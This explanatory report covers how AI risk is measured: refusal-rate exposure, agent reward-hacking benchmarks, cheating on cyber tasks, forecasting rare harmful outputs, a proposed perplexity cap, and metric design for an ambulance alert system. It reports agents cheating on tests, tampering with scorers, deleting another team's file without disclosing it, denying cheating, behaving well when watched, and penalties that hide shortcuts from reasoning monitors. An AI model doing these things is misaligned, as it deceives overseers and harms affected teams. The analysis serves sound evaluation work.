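They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to estimate how common each type of request is. The last column below follows from the formula:

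| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but their formula gives different values. With either the reported or the recalculated values, categories with fairly similar refusal rates differ greatly in how often users would receive an answer.

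The result estimates exposure but not severity. One answer that encourages a suicide could do more harm than thousands of sexual stories. The formula also assumes that the model refuses real users as often as test prompts, but people who badly want an answer may write more persuasive requests than those in a benchmark.

### One cheating rate for many tasks

Gray Swan also tests agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, this share ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

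*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

Agents that behave very differently can have the same average score. An agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario has the same average as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second agent would be a poor choice for a company whose work resembles that one scenario, but a company with different work might prefer it. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as the average, so a buyer can check the tasks closest to its own.

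The small number of scenarios also limits precision. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Intervals that wide leave the order of the leading models uncertain, although they can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. By the rule of three, an agent that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12% of similar ones. Repeating the same scenarios would not lower that limit, because the uncertainty is about untested scenarios. The limit also assumes that Gray Swan's scenarios are a random sample of the work people give to agents, but they come from only 11 environments.

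*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that all but one of them cheated. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. A model can therefore appear to have crossed a capability threshold on a test of hacking skill when it has only looked up the answer.

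Kouremetis's 37.1% is the share of passes that involved cheating, so it is not directly comparable with NIST's earlier finding of cheating in 0.3% of all logs from Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis's cheated passes make up about 15% of all attempts, still about 50 times NIST's figure.

Instructions also changed how often models cheated. Kouremetis reports that cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, although those instructions increased it in four models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

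Other agents' behaviour can influence whether an agent cheats even more than its instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. The figure was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

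A company that plans to run agents in teams can't assume that a rate measured on single agents will apply. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low rate could partly reflect good behaviour under observation. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps prevent developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from recognising a test.

### When a penalty hides the evidence

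Cheating rates include only detected cheating. One way to detect it is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this becomes less reliable if training penalizes a model for what it writes there.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 runs and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then retrains it with a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. The retrained model still takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 runs but mentions only 40. A team that tracked only the mentions would report that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when the number had not changed and the share the team missed had risen from 10% to 60%.

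Such a penalty would turn a useful warning sign into a training target, an example of Goodhart's law. It would also weaken a safeguard, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the controls a KCI might measure. To detect this kind of change, a developer needs a separate record of what the model did, such as its file edits, to compare with its stated plans.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Even an accurate test can miss rare failures. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send deployed models billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 3,000 harmful answers per million queries.

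Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from the same queries. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that both received refusals may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the way the highest ones are spread helps predict what will happen with many more queries. The method works as follows:

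1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries expected in real use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*. Testers can sample many answers and count the harmful ones. More cheaply, they can pick a specific harmful answer and calculate its probability from the numbers the model assigns to each successive piece of text.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
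4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries than any in the test, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

A straight line on this scale means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, −ln *p* is 10 for the query at the top 1% and 7 for the query at the top 0.1%. The factor is 0.7, and the forecast runs on from there:

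| Riskiest query among | −ln *p* | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | measured |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 9% | forecast |

If this curve held, the riskiest 1% of queries would produce about five harmful answers in every million queries of real use. A test that ran each of its 1,000 queries once would almost certainly produce no such answers.

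The forecast is sensitive to the few values it starts from. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries would drop from 3% to 1.5% if −ln *p* at the top 0.1% had been 7.5 instead of 7, and would rise to 6% if it had been 6.5.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close.

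The new method's average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

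The method assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, which will be false if attackers invent new techniques or adapt to refusals. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

The forecasts may also fail when extrapolated further. Jones and colleagues report accurate forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in a day means multiplying by a million. Nobody has confirmed that the line stays straight over that longer range, so Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating software reliability applies there. The method is most useful for finding problems early. A steep line is a good reason to fix a model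 before release, even if a shallow one can't prove that the model is safe.

### A proposed cap on perplexity

All these tests concern particular dangers. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit based on one general measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

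Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that a four-token passage is hidden from the model during training, and that it later gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

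perplexity = (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(−1/4) = 0.01^(−1/4) ≈ 3.16

A perplexity of 3.16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss, which is 1.15 in this example.

OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two losses, perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14 and the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. These are modest changes for such a large gain in ability.

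Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. This agreement has the same if-then form as a key risk indicator (KRI) paired with a key control indicator (KCI). Perplexity would indicate the risk, and the monitoring milestone would be the required control.

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, so it can serve as a leading indicator. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the proposal's most prominent critic, agrees that loss can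 help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The main gap is that nobody has shown how likely any harm becomes at a loss of 0.76 or 0.70, so a limit at either value would rest on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Yu and colleagues make the related point that perplexity, when used in safety benchmarks, measures how well a model fits a text and does not directly estimate the risk of an adverse event.

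### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes these drawbacks with figures.

The most basic drawback is that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

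| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly finds little difference between OpenAI's pretraining figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly.

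In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training adjusts, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval, 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

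Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter.

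A subtler version would need only a small change. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give the correct token a probability of one in a billion at one position in every hundred. The loss becomes:

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.96

That is close to GPT-3.5's figure, even though the model predicts the other 99% of tokens as well as before. If the tokens it avoids have easy substitutes, the model might remain almost as useful. A cap would give organisations a reason to make a score look worse, whereas in most of the earlier cases they had reason to make it look better.

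Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a badly designed task may learn to cheat elsewhere.

Larsen and colleagues accept that the proposal is incomplete but still favour it, because further limits could be added to a first standard later. This is a good reply to the complaint that perplexity measures only part of what matters. It is less convincing against Kaplan's last objection, since a cap that shifted work into a riskier kind of training could increase the danger while slowing progress. Larsen and colleagues think the benefits of a standard would probably outweigh such effects, but neither side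 has data from an actual cap.

They are more worried that companies would keep inventing better training methods that went unused while the cap was in force. A company that broke the agreement, or stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms.

A shared limit would also need a shared scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and models that divide text into tokens differently produce different figures for the same passage. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set. Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies, is detached from evaluations that people can act on, and misses advances outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

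Besides loss, Kaplan would track three quantities: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are more closely related to the loss of human control that both companies say they fear, but they are harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring might hide that ability from its testers.

The two companies also differ on who would do the checking. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, then briefly retrain a model to see whether its developer had hidden some of its ability.

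## How an organisation can choose a few metrics for one system

Developers of frontier models have to worry about thousands of possible uses. A hospital, council or ambulance service usually has one system with one use, and knows roughly who could get hurt. It can therefore choose its metrics by working backwards from a decision it has to make:

1. Name the decision that the numbers will inform, such as whether to launch the system, adjust it or switch it off, and the person who will make that decision.
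2. List the harms that the system could cause or fail to prevent, and who would suffer each one.
3. For each serious harm, choose the observable quantity closest to it. If that quantity is a proxy, plan to compare it now and then with an independent measure.
4. Add one performance measure, which helps engineers find out why a harm is rising, and one measure of the safeguards.
5. For each measure, write down the exposure, the comparator, the threshold and the action that follows a breach.
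6. Record the failures that none of the measures would reveal.
7. Set a date for reviewing the measures, and bring it forward if the system or its users change.

The order of the steps matters. The developer of the health-need score started from the spending data it had and built a score that predicted spending well, instead of health need. Step 5 should come before anyone sees the results, as the EU AI Act requires for tests before sale. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, also recommends recording the reasons for each threshold and any conflicts between thresholds.

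### Where the published guides differ

Suppose an ambulance service buys a system that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and survival often depends on whether someone nearby starts chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. The service takes 200,000 calls a year, 1% of which involve a cardiac arrest. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the system flags 1,800 of the 2,000 arrests, misses 200 and raises 9,900 false alarms.

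The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for public bodies that buy AI, gives a "good range" for each common metric. The invented system does well on some and badly on others:

| | GovAI Coalition's range | Call system | A program that never raises an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85–100% | 95% | 99% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 70–100% | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | 70–100% | 15% | no alerts |
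| F1 | below 0.5 is poor | 0.26 | 0 |

To reach 70% precision without missing more arrests, the supplier would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.4%. Whether the service should insist on that depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If the dispatcher only has to ask one more question, 15% precision may be acceptable. The coalition warns that its ranges vary with context, but a busy buyer may well copy the table and overlook the warning.

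*Statement 12*, from Australia's digital agency, requires government agencies to select metrics appropriate to the system, work out the possible harms from each type of error and document the trade-offs. It lists eleven types of metric, from precision to the well-being of the people who operate the system, but gives no ranges for them.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers the most detailed method, though only for image analysis. The user first describes the problem in a "fingerprint", which includes how common each class is and whether some errors are worse than others. The user then follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to several complementary metrics.

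The guides disagree most clearly about errors of unequal severity. The GovAI Coalition suggests F1 for gunshot detection because both missed shots and false alarms matter. But F1 doesn't let the user choose how much each error counts, as the melanoma app showed. Where some errors are worse than others, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost, which lets the user set those weights. They still list F-scores as an option for assessing a single class, although their co-author Van Calster later led the review that criticised F1.

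For the ambulance service, expected cost is the better choice because missing a cardiac arrest is so much worse than asking an unnecessary question. But nobody has shown that following any of these guides leads to fewer people getting hurt. Maier-Hein and colleagues relied on expert consensus partly because there is no way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another.

### When the harm is too rare to count

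The third step is hardest when the worst harm almost never happens. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while starting up a unit. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosions killed 15 people. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), injury statistics had improved before the explosions while the refinery's protection against major accidents got worse.

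The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, examined BP's five US refineries. It found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence". A campaign to make workers hold the handrail can lower the injury rate, because most personal injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, but it does nothing about the leaks, corrosion and faulty equipment that cause explosions.

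Choosing better metrics would not have been enough for BP. The Baker Panel found that the company already tracked some relevant figures but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. BP also combined the refineries' data as reports moved up the company, so senior managers did not see separate figures for each site. Near misses were probably underreported as well.

After the accident, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop better indicators. The resulting standard, RP 754, came out in April 2010. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) describes its four tiers:

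| Tier | What companies count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with more serious consequences | A leak that injures workers |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | A smaller leak above a set quantity |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems that stopped short of tiers 1 and 2 | Equipment exceeding its safe operating limits |
| 4 | How well the company carries out its safety routines | Inspections of critical equipment completed on time |

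The lower tiers provide evidence long before an explosion. Suppose that pressure reaches a dangerous level 100 times a year, and an explosion happens only if three barriers all fail. If each fails independently one time in 100, the refinery can expect an explosion every 10,000 years. If poor maintenance makes one barrier fail half the time, the expected interval drops to 200 years. The refinery would still have a 95% chance of getting through the next decade without an explosion, so its accident record would probably not show the problem. But the barrier would fail about ten out of 20 tests.

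In a chapter on process safety, the National Academies likewise note that one barrier's failure may go unnoticed until a second or third has failed, and they conclude that every barrier needs a metric. Barriers can also fail together, for instance when one power cut disables two of them. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this shared weakness.

The equivalent of a tier 3 event for an AI system is a dangerous error that someone or something else stopped in time, such as a misread prescription that a pharmacist corrected. A rise in reports of these near misses may mean more danger or better reporting, so an organisation should prefer to count events that its software logs automatically.

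RP 754 has weaknesses of its own. To compare sites of different sizes, it multiplies the number of tier 1 or tier 2 events by 200,000 and divides by total hours worked, which gives events per 100 workers per year. A refinery that halved its workforce through automation would double its rate without more leaks. According to the American Petroleum Institute's slides, all three labour unions left the drafting committee in August 2009. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepted the standard but noted that the committee had also lacked environmental groups, community leaders and regulators.

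By 2012, companies with 91% of US refining capacity were reporting their figures to the institute. This shows that the industry adopted the standard, but doesn't show that refineries had fewer explosions.

### Measures that test a safety claim

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, ties each safety metric to an argument. The manufacturer has to argue in writing, with evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. This argument, called a safety case, consists of many smaller claims, any of which could turn out to be false.

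*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. If the quantity breaches the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs correcting. The smoothness of a car's cornering is an ordinary performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it. If a car's camera misses 1% of pedestrians, that rate is only a metric until someone sets a threshold for it, based on how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for.

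An organisation can use this definition to test its own list. If nobody can say which claim a proposed measure could disprove, the measure probably belongs on another list. The ambulance service, for example, might claim that dispatchers will still recognise many of the arrests that the system misses. It can measure the share they recognise and decide the lowest share it will accept.

A breach can also happen by chance. In Koopman and Kane's example, a fleet is allowed one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and a single incident does not necessarily disprove the claim that it meets this limit. A fleet with exactly that rate has a 26% chance of two or more incidents in 100 million kilometres, and a 2% chance of four or more. An alarm set to go off at two incidents would often be false, but waiting for four would delay the response to a real problem.

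The opposite error, where a claim is false but its indicator stays within limits, is more worrying. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that this can happen, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. They propose checking the indicators themselves. If a serious accident happens and no indicator had breached its threshold beforehand, the set of indicators has a gap. This check is easy, but it comes too late to prevent the accident that reveals the gap. They also suggest watching for cases where a high-level indicator breaches its threshold before any lower-level one does, which can expose a gap before anyone gets hurt.

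### What happened in Copenhagen

A real system much like the invented one shows which claims a service should test. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a 2026 review, found that researchers had seldom tested dispatch software in prospective studies. One exception is *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service.

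On its own, the Copenhagen model beat the dispatchers at finding arrests, with a sensitivity of 85.0% compared with their 77.5%. Its precision was only 17.8%, compared with 55.8% for the dispatchers, who would themselves have fallen short of the GovAI Coalition's range. When the model suspected an arrest, software decided at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert. The researchers then looked at the arrests that a national register confirmed:

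| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started giving resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in recognition runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, but an improvement that large was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests.

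That figure is much higher than the dispatchers' overall 77.5%, probably because the trial covered only arrests that the model had flagged. Most arrests that were easy for the model to detect were also easy for the dispatchers. An alert helps only when the model is right and the dispatcher would have been wrong, and comparing the two sensitivities doesn't show how often that happens.

Dispatchers also ignored some correct alerts. If they had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances at top priority, or 28 for each extra arrest. Blomberg and colleagues suggest more training for dispatchers and fewer false alerts. Both are sensible, since dispatchers who know that four out of five alerts are false have some reason to doubt them.

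The reported sensitivity of 85.0% also left out calls that the model did not process. Its servers were too small, so it processed only 74.7% of calls. The downtime affected calls with and without arrests about equally, so the model would have flagged about 63% of all arrests (85.0% × 74.7%).

### Five measures for the invented system

The ambulance service has to decide each quarter whether to keep the alerts on, adjust them or turn them off. The most serious harm is an arrest that nobody recognises during the call. Suppose that, before launch, dispatchers recognised 80% of arrests. The table shows four things that could happen afterwards, using invented figures:

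| | Recognised among the 1,800 arrests the system flags | Recognised among the 200 it misses | Total recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1,500 | 100 | 1,600 (80%) |
| Dispatchers ignore the alerts | 1,500 | 100 | 1,600 (80%) |
| Alerts prompt them to recognise half of the flagged arrests they used to miss | 1,650 | 100 | 1,750 (87.5%) |
| The same, but they stop suspecting an arrest when there is no alert | 1,650 | 20 | 1,670 (83.5%) |

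The system's sensitivity is 90% after every kind of launch, so it can't tell the service which of these happened. The service therefore needs to count what dispatchers recognise. It hopes for the third row and builds its five measures around it:

| Measure | Expected | Threshold | Action after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests that the dispatcher did not recognise | 62 or 63 of 500 a quarter | More than 80 | Review the recordings, and pause the alerts if they contributed |
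| The same, for callers who need an interpreter | 12 or 13 of 100 a year | More than 16 | Review the recordings and test the system in those languages |
| Extra top-priority ambulances sent because of false alerts | 5 a day | More than 8 a day over a month | Raise the decision threshold |
| Share of all confirmed arrests that the system flagged, including during downtime | 90% a quarter | Below 87% | Check the servers, then recent software changes |
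| Unflagged arrests that the dispatcher recognised | 25 of 50 a quarter | Fewer than 18 | Retrain dispatchers, using calls without alerts |

The first three metrics measure risk, the fourth measures performance and the fifth measures the safeguard. The first is compared with the year before launch, when dispatchers failed to recognise about 100 cardiac arrests a quarter. A randomised comparison like Copenhagen's would give stronger evidence.

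The third measure stands in for the harm to other patients who wait longer because their ambulance went to a false alarm. Waiting times would measure that harm more directly, but they also depend on traffic, staffing and the weather. If dispatchers followed every alert and the Copenhagen pattern held, the 9,900 false alarms would lead to about ten extra top-priority ambulances a day. The service assumes that dispatchers will act on half of these alarms. It has to judge how many ambulances it can spare, and in some places that may be none. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, describe shortages of available ambulances as common. The main outcome in their Swedish trial was based on which patient got the first available ambulance, so they too measured the dispatcher's decision and not just the model's score.

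The fifth measure matters most in the last row of the first table, where dispatchers have come to rely on the system. They still recognise more arrests than before launch, so a comparison with the previous year looks good. The number they fail to recognise rises to about 82 a quarter, but it would exceed the threshold of 80 in only about six quarters out of ten. However, of every 50 arrests the system does not flag, dispatchers now recognise only about 5 instead of 25, a much larger drop than chance would produce.

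The second measure is the least precise. If the system flags 90 of the 100 arrests reported through an interpreter, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%, so it may miss 6% to 17% of such arrests. For the other 1,900 arrests, the interval is about 89% to 91%. Pooling three years of data would narrow the smaller group's interval to about 86% to 93%, but the service would have to wait three years and assume that the system had not changed.

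Small numbers also affect where to put the threshold. Suppose the true rate at which dispatchers fail to recognise arrests in this group is 20%, compared with the expected 12.5%. A threshold of more than 20 in 100 would detect the problem in only 44% of years. A threshold of more than 16 would detect it in 81%, but would also cause a false alarm in about 12% of years when nothing was wrong. The lower threshold is better here because a breach only requires listening to some recordings, which takes little effort. If a breach meant switching off the system, the service would need stronger evidence.

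All five measures would miss one kind of failure. Suppose an elderly man collapses, the system raises no alert, the dispatcher does not suspect an arrest, and the service sends no ambulance. He dies at home, and his doctor records heart disease as the cause. His case never enters the arrest register, so it does not count as an unrecognised arrest or as one that the system failed to flag. If the system had raised an alert and the dispatcher had ignored it, the service would even have recorded the alert as a false alarm.

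The service should note this gap next to the five measures. It could also look for such cases once a year by matching its calls against death records, but it would have to judge from the recordings which of those people had been in cardiac arrest.

### One combined score or separate minimums

Managers often want a single score, particularly when they have to choose between suppliers. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another even though it fails on something critical. His subject is software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a lost minus sign matters more than a misspelt word, but the argument applies equally to emergency calls:

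| Score out of 100, each with a weight of 25% | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests flagged, all callers | 94 | 90 |
| Arrests flagged, callers with an interpreter | 60 | 88 |
| Calls processed | 99 | 82 |
| Dispatchers' satisfaction | 95 | 80 |
| Average | 87 | 85 |

Supplier A has the higher average because its scores for server reliability and staff satisfaction offset its low score for missing 40% of arrests in one group. In general, if the critical item has weight *w*, a system can offset a loss of *d* points on it by gaining *w* × *d* ÷ (1 − *w*) points on the average of the other items. Here, a gain of just over 9 points offsets the loss of 28. Giving the critical item a heavier weight makes such offsetting harder but doesn't rule it out.

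Combined scores can also include measures that tend to move in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that models' results on two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.56, so a model that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. In a composite of three refusal benchmarks, the average correlation between the benchmarks was also negative (−0.18) until the researchers reversed the direction of one score.

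With separate minimums, a system has to pass on every item. If the minimum is 80, Supplier B passes and Supplier A fails. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes such a rule for five dimensions, including risk and human control. Under this rule, the lower end of each confidence interval must also clear the minimum in safety-critical uses. Lonkar similarly uses the cautious end of the interval for critical errors.

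That caution can make a good system fail. If the minimum sensitivity for callers with an interpreter were 85%, a system that flagged 90 of 100 arrests would fail, because its interval starts at 83%. Setting several minimums also makes it more likely that a good system will fail one by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing them all. A service that takes this approach has to collect enough cases first or accept that it will reject some good systems.

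Separate minimums can also miss failures that appear only when two results are considered together. Suppose that dispatchers recognise 85% of arrests within two minutes and give correct instructions in 85% of arrests. The share of patients who get both could be from 70% to 85%. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) describes a benchmark, NESSiE, that counts a model as successful only if it both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The ambulance service could likewise count the patients who got both prompt recognition and correct instructions.

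Separate minimums are the safer basis for deciding whether to launch a high-risk system, because staff satisfaction cannot make up for a patient's arrest going unrecognised. Setting the minimums still requires a judgement about how bad each error is, an objection Van Calster and colleagues raised in the case of sepsis. Once several systems have passed, an organisation can reasonably choose between them by expected harm. Expected harm is also a combined score, but it adds harms in a common unit, whereas the suppliers' average adds arrests to staff satisfaction. Saparning allows weighted averages only for low-risk administrative systems.

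### How many measures, and how often to change them

A longer list of metrics covers more types of failure but also raises the chance of a false alarm. The Australian and GovAI guides both encourage organisations to look at many kinds of evidence, while *Statement 12* warns that irrelevant metrics can lead to false incidents. If each measure has a 2% chance of breaching its threshold in a quarter when nothing is wrong, five independent measures give a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and fifty give a 64% chance. Staff who investigate a false alarm most quarters will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

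The metrics in a long list can also all miss the same thing. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 research papers. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Most assessed the model or its output, and only a quarter assessed how people interacted with that output, which is where the Copenhagen system had problems.

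Rismani and colleagues found that only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for judging the result. Almost none tracked changes over time, and they found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm to users. Their search covered computing research up to early 2024, so it doesn't show what companies measure in practice. But an organisation that picked 50 measures from this literature could easily have no count of the people its system had hurt.

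The best compromise is to set action thresholds for only a few measures and use the others to investigate when a threshold is breached. If the number of unrecognised cardiac arrests rises, the ambulance service will want to know about audio quality, languages, shift patterns and software versions, but it doesn't need a threshold for each of them.

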